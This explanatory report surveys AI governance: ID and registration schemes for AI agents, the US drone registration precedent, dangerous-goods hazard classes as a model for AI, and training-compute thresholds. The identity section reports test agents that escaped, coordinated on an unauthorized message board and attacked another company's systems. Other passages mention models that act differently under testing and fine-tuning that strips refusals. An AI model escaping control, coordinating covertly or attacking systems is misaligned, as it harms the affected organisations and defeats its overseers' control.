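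The agents available in mid-2025 needed the user to enter a name and a credit card for each purchase, so the seller knew who was buying. An agent that works alone for days may not give the seller this information. Hadfield therefore wants the law to require public registration of agents. If a legislature decides that the user or the developer is liable for whatever an agent does, the seller could use the register to find out whom to sue. As with models, officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law, and businesses would then have to stop dealing with it.

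Hadfield also thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Roman Republic gave it to towns, and modern law gives it to corporations. Tracing every transaction back to the people behind an organization is expensive, and it can seem unreasonable to hold those people responsible for acts they could not foresee. The same may become true of agents. Hadfield would require an agent with legal personhood to hold assets or insurance, so that anyone who won a case against it could collect.

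The comparison with corporations is weakest on copying. If an agent that owes $1 million can be duplicated, the law must decide whether the duplicate owes the money too. Otherwise the profits could go to one copy while the debt stayed with another. Personhood could also protect people who should be liable. A user could put $100 into an agent, have it take large risks and lose only the $100. Courts sometimes make founders pay when they do this with companies, but there is little reason to recreate the problem while a person or company can still be found behind each agent.

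### What an ID would contain

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. They chose such a small unit because two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example if one received different instructions or an attacker hijacked it. Under their definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance.

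The ID would have an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which could include:

- the system's documentation, safety certificates and test results;
- earlier incidents involving the instance, the user or the whole system;
- the system prompt, or at least whether it contains an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards;
- any instance that created this one, and any that it has created.

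When one agent starts many others, IDs that all point back to the first would help investigators. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who orders an influence campaign, for which the agent creates a separate instance to work on each target. With such IDs, an investigator who caught one instance could find the rest.

The deployer, the company that runs the system for users, would be the natural issuer of IDs. It could create them automatically, as a website creates session numbers, while a government office could not process so many applications. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. More than 1,200 of them had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate, and about 700 carried out the attack.

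An ID is of little use if anyone can forge it. Encrypted connections already prevent people from altering an ID on its way to the recipient, and digital signatures can prevent them from inventing one and attributing it to a reputable company. Preventing someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues suggest adapting standards that record the origin of images and text to create this link. The recipient must still trust the company that wrote the ID.

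Even a perfect ID would not identify the agents that worry people most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to present one, and a criminal's agents would have no reason to either. IDs would help mainly by letting services be more cautious with agents that lack one. Chan and colleagues suggest that payment services could limit how many requests these agents make, but they think the agents should still have access.

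### Standards and laws since 2025

In late 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity systems for AI agents as too new to judge. Governments have since started work on several of these systems.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on adapting existing login and permission standards to AI agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project would look for ways to trace an agent's actions to the person who authorized it (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The government has the same difficulty with its own agents. US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief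 Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

China released a national standard for connecting agents in June. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and is meant to cover all AI agents. The standard is partly a commercial measure, since companies could build products more cheaply from standardized components.

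Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate on July 21. The bill would let people send agents to shop or manage accounts for them on large online platforms, and the platforms would have to admit the agents. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the companies that provide the agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), certifying that they protect users' data, follow users' instructions and keep records that others can audit. A summary of the draft from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), calls this a registry of trusted agents, but because it would list companies, it is closer to a list of car makers than a register of cars. The FTC could remove a company that broke the rules.

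Estonia's proposal identifies the user instead. Every resident already has an 11-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and government offices use. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) stresses that the code is not secret and that knowing someone else's is useless without the matching card or passcodes. Estonians also delegate tasks formally. For example, an accountant logs in to the tax office under her own code, and the system records which client she acts for, what the client has allowed and when the permission ends. The system currently can't distinguish a software agent doing the same work from the client.

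Under the design Ilves describes, a person would get a second code, probably beginning with 9, that software acting on their behalf would use. The code would not belong to any particular agent, because one person might run dozens in a day and replace them often. Ilves says the plan creates neither rights nor personhood, although news reports in June mentioned legal rights for bots.

The bill has since become narrower. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that companies will be excluded at first and that each individual may register only one agent. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent in 11 pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that a code alone would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely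 as a citizen can with an ID card. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, but *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on November 12.

| Scheme | What gets an identity | Who issues or records it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Each agent | A public register | The user or developer, or eventually the agent, as the legislature decides |
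| Chan and colleagues | Each instance | Mainly the deployer | Left to existing law; the ID provides evidence |
| S. 5051 | Each company that provides agents | The FTC | The provider for breaking its duties; otherwise unsettled |
| Estonia | A person's software | A shared government register | Unsettled, but the code leads to the person |

An ID can show who was involved in a transaction, but not who should pay if it goes wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. If the hotel could see a signed limit of $300 a night and charged $900, it would have little excuse. If the user never set a limit, the same ID would prove that the agent had permission to book, and the user, the hotel and the agent's provider could still dispute who should pay. S. 5051 has no rule for sharing such losses. Roll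 Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley has announced legislation to make technology companies liable for a more serious harm, attacks by their agents.

### The precedent of drones

Small drones are probably the closest precedent. They are cheap, they act at a distance from their owners, and hobbyists were using them in large numbers before the government had a register.

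The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring drone registration in December 2015. Each hobbyist paid $5 and received one number to put on all their drones. The rule applied to drones weighing more than 250 grams. This limit came from an expert group's estimate that an object hitting someone's head with 80 joules of energy had a 30 percent chance of killing them. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 meters per second has about that much energy.

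Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first month, and about 770,000 had registered by March 2017, which shows that a cheap online form can register many people quickly. The figures do not give a compliance rate, because they leave out everyone who ignored the rule.

In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the rule requiring hobbyists to register their drones. John Taylor, a drone owner, had pointed to a 2012 law that forbade the FAA to make any new rule about model aircraft, and the court agreed that registration was such a rule. It found that the agency lacked the authority to require registration, but found nothing wrong with registration itself. The FAA offered to refund hobbyists' fees and delete their records. Congress restored the requirement that December.

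People on the ground can't read the number painted on a flying drone, so the FAA added Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of the pilot or the takeoff point. Pilots had to comply by September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement for six months because add-on transmitters were hard to get. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA was building a system to give police drone owners' details, but had no timetable for finishing it. So eight and a half years after registration began, police who saw a suspicious drone often still couldn't find out who owned it.

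Experience with drones suggests that a register of AI agents could enroll many people long before it helped anyone catch a wrongdoer. Registration thresholds can also influence product design. In 2019 DJI released a 249-gram drone, light enough for hobbyists to fly without registering.

Agents would be harder to register than drones for two reasons. First, a drone's weight is easy to measure and gives some indication of the damage it can do, but no comparable measurement exists for an agent, whose capacity for harm depends mostly on the accounts and tools its user connects to it. Second, an unregistered agent can pass for a person or ordinary software, whereas an unregistered drone is still recognizable as a drone.

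### The privacy of the people behind agents

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) worries about what IDs would reveal about users. Someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and allows for a job interview their employer mustn't hear about reveals far more than someone who visits several airline websites. If the agent showed the same ID everywhere, the airline, the clinic and the recruiter could combine their records. Advertisers already track people across websites, but they have to guess at intentions that an agent's instructions state outright.

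IDs could also help attackers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that they could be used to single out particular agents and their users.

Much of this risk comes from how a scheme is designed. Flanagan points out that a service can often verify that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission. Login systems can already give a user a different identifier at each website, so the websites cannot match their records. Agents could use separate identifiers in the same way. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as the control of critical infrastructure, and might let only the authorities see it.

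By this standard Estonia's plan carries more risk than most, because its codes can be traced to a named person in a shared register. Ilves would answer that Estonians already have a universal code and that it has not led to the identity theft Americans fear. That answer is more reassuring about fraud than about surveillance. An official who could see everything done under someone's agent code might learn far more about that person than from their tax and prescription records. A country without a universal personal code would also give up more privacy than Estonia by adopting the plan.

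Under Remote ID, a drone broadcasts an identifying number that anyone nearby can receive, but only the FAA can link the number to the drone's owner, and it shares that information with law enforcement. A federal appeals court upheld the system in 2022, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open can seldom expect their location to stay private. An AI agent that reads its user's medical letters is not operating in the open, so the case for withholding the user's name is stronger than it is for a drone owner.

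IDs are also more useful in some interactions than in others. A bank has good reason to know who authorized an agent to move $50,000, but a newspaper doesn't need to know whose agent is reading its front page. Chan and colleagues think IDs make the most sense for financial transactions and for contact with real people. They also warn that hiding a name from most recipients gives only partial protection, since anyone who obtains it can pass it on.

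## Can AI models be classed like dangerous goods?

An official who has identified an AI model still needs to know how dangerous it is. Governments have long judged the danger of acids, explosives, viruses and nuclear fuel, and some proposals would adapt their methods to AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, would have US agencies set hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs.

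### How a liquid becomes "flammable"

Many governments base their transport rules on the United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2019), which first appeared in 1956. The recommendations sort goods by type of hazard into nine classes, including explosives, gases, flammable liquids, radioactive material and a miscellaneous class. The classes are not numbered in order of danger.

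Whether a liquid counts as flammable depends mainly on its flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapor to ignite. Under the US version of the rule, eCFR's *§ 173.120 Class 3—Definitions*, the flash point must be no higher than 60 °C, with some exceptions. The rule also names standard methods for measuring the flash point, so two laboratories testing the same liquid should get nearly the same result.

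Most substances are also assigned to one of three packing groups, for high, medium and low danger, which help determine how strong the packaging must be. A flammable liquid that starts to boil at 35 °C or below is in the high group. Of the others, those with a flash point below 23 °C are in the medium group and the rest are in the low group. Acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers, has a flash point of about −20 °C and boils at 56 °C, so it is in the medium group.

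Each entry in the UN list also has a number, such as 1090 for acetone. If a product is not listed by name, the sender must use the narrowest general entry that fits, such as "alcohols, not otherwise specified" or, failing that, "flammable liquid, not otherwise specified".

Small quantities are exempt from most of the rules. The limit for each bottle or can depends on the substance, and the whole package may usually weigh up to 30 kilograms. Celluloid table tennis balls are completely exempt if each weighs no more than 3 grams and the package contains no more than 500 grams of them. The rules are meant to keep trade moving as well as prevent accidents, so they mostly govern how people carry a substance, not whether they may own it.

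### Lists, tonnages and enrichment

The US Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of named pathogens and toxins. McKernon and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a register of AI models, and explain that laboratories must disclose which agents they will handle, who has access and how they keep the agents secure. Inspectors check this information, and officials run background checks on key staff. Although this is officially called registration, it is in substance a license, because a laboratory may not hold a listed agent until officials have approved it.

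Experts decide what goes on the US list of select agents and toxins. The law requires a review every two years, according to the Federal Register (2024). The reviewers considered each agent's ability to cause disease and whether treatments exist, according to APHIS, the US Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. They also considered whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research into treating the disease. After the latest review, five agents came off the list in January 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024).

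The EU's chemicals law, REACH, bases its registration rules on quantity. McKernon and colleagues report that companies must register any substance they make or import in the EU in amounts above one tonne a year. They must also supply safety data, and more data at higher tonnages. Tonnage roughly indicates how many people a substance will reach, but it is a poor guide to how harmful the substance is, so REACH also requires special authorization for substances of high concern.

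The threshold for uranium is based on a property of the material, its share of the isotope uranium-235. That share is about 0.7 percent in natural uranium, and enrichment raises it. International practice treats uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched and controls it more strictly. The danger increases gradually with enrichment, so the exact line is a convention, but it is still useful because inspectors can measure enrichment and because enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide.

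| Design | What brings an item under the rule | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN hazard classes | A measured property | The result of a capability evaluation | Danger also depends on users, tools and safeguards |
| Select Agent Program | A name on an official list | A list of named models | Anyone with the weights can make an altered version |
| REACH | Tonnes made or imported each year | Training compute, or the number of users | Copies have no mass |
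| Uranium threshold | Enrichment of 20 percent or more | Training compute | Better methods reach the same capability with less compute |

These schemes rely, to different degrees, on a stable property, a repeatable test, a physical thing that takes effort to make and move, and a known way of causing harm.

### Where AI models differ

Acetone has the same flash point no matter who has it, but the danger of an AI model that finds flaws in software depends on who uses it and what they connect it to. A bank's security team could use such a model to fix the bank's systems, while a criminal who had removed its refusals could use it to break into them.

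A model's danger can also change after release, even if nobody alters its weights. It rises when someone gives the model better tools or lets it compute for longer, and falls when software companies fix the flaws it can find. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues that product safety law assumes a clear chain of control from manufacturer to product, and that this assumption stops holding as AI systems learn and adapt. The warning is fair, but much of the change comes from people who fine-tune a model or build software around it, and the law can impose duties on those people if officials can find them.

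The flash point test does allow for changes caused by evaporation. For some mixtures, the US rule requires a laboratory to measure the flash point, let up to a tenth of the liquid evaporate, measure again and use the lower result. Officials could similarly test a model before and after fine-tuning and use the more dangerous result. But evaporation changes a liquid fairly predictably, whereas users can modify a model in countless ways. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

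The physical difference between models and dangerous goods is even greater. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both could cause irreversible catastrophes, but notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once the weights are public. Limiting the quantity of a dangerous good such as acetone reduces the danger, because a liter can do less damage than a tanker full. Quantity limits do not carry over to models, because one copy of a model's weights is almost as dangerous as a thousand when whoever has it can make the others at almost no cost.

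The rules for uranium may carry over to AI hardware. Running thousands of AI agents at once takes many specialized chips, which are expensive physical objects that officials can count. This makes the uranium rules a better precedent for controlling chips and data centers than for controlling models. The closest equivalent to quantity for a model is training compute, but that measures the computation used to train the model, not how many copies are in circulation.

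Pathogens are a closer match for model weights because a small sample can multiply into a large one. The Select Agent Program exempts small amounts of toxins (Federal Select Agent Program, *2024 SA Grams*, 2024) but has no such exemption for living agents.

Finally, people understand the harm from dangerous goods better than the harm from AI models. A firefighter who sees a flammable-liquid sign on a truck knows what could happen and how to respond. Experts can describe how a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack. But they disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control and what would follow, so a hazard label on such a model would warn people without showing them how to respond.

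A general-purpose model could also present several hazards at once. This is less of a problem, because the UN rules already cover goods that are, for instance, both toxic and corrosive. A table shows which hazard determines the class, and the sender declares the others as subsidiary hazards.

### Classing goods without good measurements

Supporters of the comparison can reply that dangerous-goods law is less exact than the flash point suggests. The UN rules classify solids that can catch fire through friction by analogy with existing entries, such as matches, "until definitive criteria are established". Officials may use a default table for fireworks instead of testing each one, because there are so many designs and test facilities can be scarce. The United Nations warns that its test manual will not "unerringly lead to a proper classification" and relies on the competence of the testing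 authority. In the United States, officials may reclassify a liquid if experience shows that it is more or less dangerous than its flash point indicates.

The UN rules also take precautions when nobody knows how dangerous a substance is. A sample on its way to a laboratory gets a provisional name and the most severe packing group possible for that name. Each package may contain no more than 2.5 kilograms. An AI regulator could likewise treat an untested model as highly dangerous. Instead of limiting quantity, it could limit the number of users, for example by allowing only vetted testers to use the model through an API until the results came in. This restriction would have to come before any release of the weights.

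The classification of explosives provides the best answer to the objection that an AI model's danger depends on its circumstances. The UN rules classify an explosive together with its packaging, because the packaging often determines how dangerous it is in transport, so a new type of package requires a new classification even if the contents are the same. Regulators could similarly class a model together with its safeguards and how people access it. The same weights might then be in a lower danger class when offered through a well-monitored API than when released for download.

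The comparison is weaker once users have the weights. An explosive normally stays in its package until it arrives, but people who download a model can remove its refusals. Officials classing an open-weight model would have to assume that some users will do this.

Under the Select Agent rules, officials can exempt a weakened strain of a listed pathogen, but the exemption ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. Restoring virulence closely resembles fine-tuning away a model's refusals. The rule is practical because laboratories that work with these agents are fairly easy to identify and inspect. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to enforce against a hobbyist with a downloaded model.

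Dangerous-goods law also imposes duties on the people who handle the goods. The UN training requirements apply even to some quantities small enough to be exempt from most other rules. McKernon and colleagues describe a US register of products containing nuclear material, which records whether having each product requires a specific license, a general license or no license. For AI, the handlers would be developers, data centers, companies that host models, and employees with access to the weights. Rules for these handlers would not depend on measuring exactly how dangerous each model is.

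Regulators can act without perfect tests, but their first AI hazard classes could be badly wrong. Classing a new product by analogy with an older one works when the older one is well understood, as matches are. But the existing model most similar to a new frontier model may be only a few months old, and researchers may still disagree about its dangers.

### What an AI hazard scheme could borrow

Graded classes are the easiest part of dangerous goods regulation to apply to AI, provided it is clear what the scheme is grading. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) describes a German proposal with five levels, from no regulation for the most harmless AI systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. The EU's AI Act has four levels, based on intended use and potential harm. *Beyond Tools and Persons* objects that a robot that comforts a grieving child and an algorithm that suggests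 videos both count as "limited risk". General-purpose models are also hard to classify this way because their many uses could place them in several levels at once. For frontier models, it makes more sense to grade the model in the form the developer offers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would grade models by hazard, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each, check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Six months is enough to write provisional levels, but these would rest heavily on expert judgment, particularly for loss of control.

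A narrower class is easier to define. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) suggests starting with advanced chemical models that meet specific risk thresholds, which could include those trained on sensitive data that is not widely accessible. A model's training data does not depend on who uses it, which makes it a more stable property than most. But the rule could miss a general-purpose model that had learned similar information from public sources.

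The US government uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this approach to the treatment of sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses.

A scheme could also decide who needs permission separately from what precautions they should take. When three species of *Brucella* bacteria left the Select Agent list, the recommended safety levels for laboratory work with them stayed the same. An AI regulator could similarly stop requiring a license for a model once equally capable ones were freely available, but keep its security standards.

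Incident reporting should also work well for AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that three state laws on frontier AI already require it. The Select Agent Program publishes figures on thefts, losses and releases. APHIS's *Publication of the 2024 Annual Report of the Federal Select Agent Program* says there were few incidents that year and none posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. Reports would be even more useful for AI, because regulators know less in advance. A serious incident could lead them to move the model involved, and similar ones, to a higher class.

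Regulators would also have to revise AI classes much faster than chemical ones. The UN committee updates its recommendations every two years, and the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) reports that the 23rd edition of the recommendations became part of the main international transport rules in January 2025. Open models may match the best closed ones in cyber capability within months, so an AI class could be out of date long before the next update.

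Under the UN rules for lithium batteries, a battery that has leaked or has a safety defect must travel under stricter rules, and nobody has to wait for the committee to reclassify it. An AI law could similarly specify in advance which events would move a model to a higher class, such as the theft of its weights or the discovery of an easy way around its safeguards.

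## Can training compute mark the threshold?

Legislators who wanted a numerical threshold for AI models, like the flash point used to classify flammable liquids, have mostly chosen training compute. Developers can calculate it fairly easily, but the amount needed to reach a given ability keeps falling.

### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

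*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only part of its network at a time, *N* includes only the active parameters.

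Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, on about 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by six gives an estimated training compute of about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but well below 10<sup>26</sup>, the usual figure in American laws and bills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the same estimate.

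Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At that rate, training Llama 3.1-405B would take 20,000 chips ten weeks. A real training run needs more chips or more time, because chips rarely run at full speed.

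Outsiders often can't use either method, because many developers publish neither a model's size nor the hardware they used. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch put at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could easily be above the EU threshold, so officials need the developer's own figures.

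### The argument over compute in 2024

Heim and Koessler made a detailed case for compute thresholds in 2024. Their most important argument is that compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures its errors in predicting data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. None of these links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

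Developers can also estimate training compute in advance, so the law can require protection against theft before training begins. A developer can't easily reduce compute without making the model worse, at least with the same training method, but it could make a model fail a particular benchmark on purpose. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, though this check is less useful when a developer owns its data centers.

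Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and about $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>. They say the rental price they assumed is rather low, and the figures exclude staff and experiments.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could know whether either number was right. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data from the training set, already occurred in models far below either threshold.

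Hooker also showed that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Comparing parameters instead of compute exaggerates the problem a little, because Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but only about five times as much training compute. Still, a compute threshold between the two would have covered only the worse model.

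Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They agreed that compute alone should not determine which safeguards a model needs, and wanted to use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look. They thought that rules for harms found in models of every size should apply to all models.

### How the laws have used it

Under President Biden's 2023 order, a company training a model above either threshold (10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models) had to tell the government about its current and planned training, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. The order did not require companies to get permission, and it directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, nobody had officially reported a model above the general threshold,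 though one biological model had probably passed the lower one. The first released model that Epoch AI estimates to be above the general threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after the order's repeal.

California's SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that succeeded it, explains that SB 1047 covered models that used 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. SB 1047 would also have prohibited developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

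The cost test would have changed the scope of SB 1047 over time without a vote. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. They cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so by late 2026 the same money would buy almost 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A model that cost less than $100 million to train would have been exempt, even if it was far above the compute threshold.

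Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but mostly requires disclosure.

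The EU's AI Act has the lowest of these general thresholds. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by another model). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, but it does not need a license.

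The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its size, the quality of its data, its capabilities and its number of users. Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is one sign of wide reach. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the compute threshold misses.

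Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that changes someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of pretraining compute, so the rule exempts almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including someone who removes its refusals. It spares thousands of small companies from duties they could hardly meet, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a change is.

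The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the most significant change is a delay for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. General-purpose models are a separate category, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on them began on August 2 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

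Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the compute threshold before enforcement began. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so, and that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

### What weakens the link with capability

The best-studied problem is that training methods improve, so the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. That rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months in 2024 work that Heim and Koessler cite. The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today.

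| Halving time | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

At the central rate, the required compute would fall below even the EU's threshold in about 27 months. The true rate could be faster. Dean Ball estimates that the cost of a given capability falls tenfold in about a year, which, after allowing for cheaper chips, implies that the required compute halves roughly every four months. But Ho's study measured how well models predict text, and the rate for a particular dangerous ability could be quite different.

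Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. It is a kind of fine-tuning in which a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning then added at most 14 percent to the compute of the large models they knew of, and customers repeated it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

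That advice looks dated now that more of the gains come from this stage. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning. A rule that counts only pretraining would miss the model, but California's law, which includes later fine-tuning, would cover it. The rule of thumb also becomes less reliable because the model produces many attempts, using about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may train on only some of them.

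Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computing. A threshold could combine the computing used for training and for answering, but the amount used for answering depends on the user, so the same model could be above the threshold on one task and below it on another.

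Adding the compute used for each answer to the training total would not help either. Llama 3.1-405B needs about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to produce a token, so even 10 million tokens of reasoning on one problem would use less than a millionth of its training compute. The total for all the answers the model ever gives would be much larger, but it would mostly measure how popular the model was.

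Distillation lets a developer benefit from a large training run without repeating it. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> parameters on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, and generates a tenth of those tokens with a larger model that has 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters. Training takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and generating the synthetic data takes another 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The total, 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, is about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though the small model may have learned many of the large one's abilities. A law could add the large model's training compute to the total, but it would then cover every small model trained on a large model's output.

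*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to stay below regulatory thresholds. This weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade. They were right that training for less time produces a worse model, but any developer who can use a better model's outputs can distill from it instead. Careful data selection has a similar effect. Hooker cites studies in which removing duplicates and poor examples let developers train on less data without losing performance.

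Small specialist models are the hardest case for a general compute threshold. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, according to the California committee's analysis, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Someone would still have had to make and test these designs. However, no threshold near 10<sup>25</sup> would cover such a system.

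Biden's lower threshold for biology was an attempt to deal with this, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them could include many laboratories. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and there was little evidence that their abilities rise predictably with compute.

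### How many models are above the thresholds?

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were probably below that level but might be above it. It did not count fine-tuned versions separately. Only a few of the 33 were above 10<sup>26</sup>, most clearly Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

In the spring of 2025, two groups published forecasts of how many AI models will exceed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the world's computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in the past. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. Epoch AI's *How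 many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) took a similar approach, starting from investment in the largest training run.

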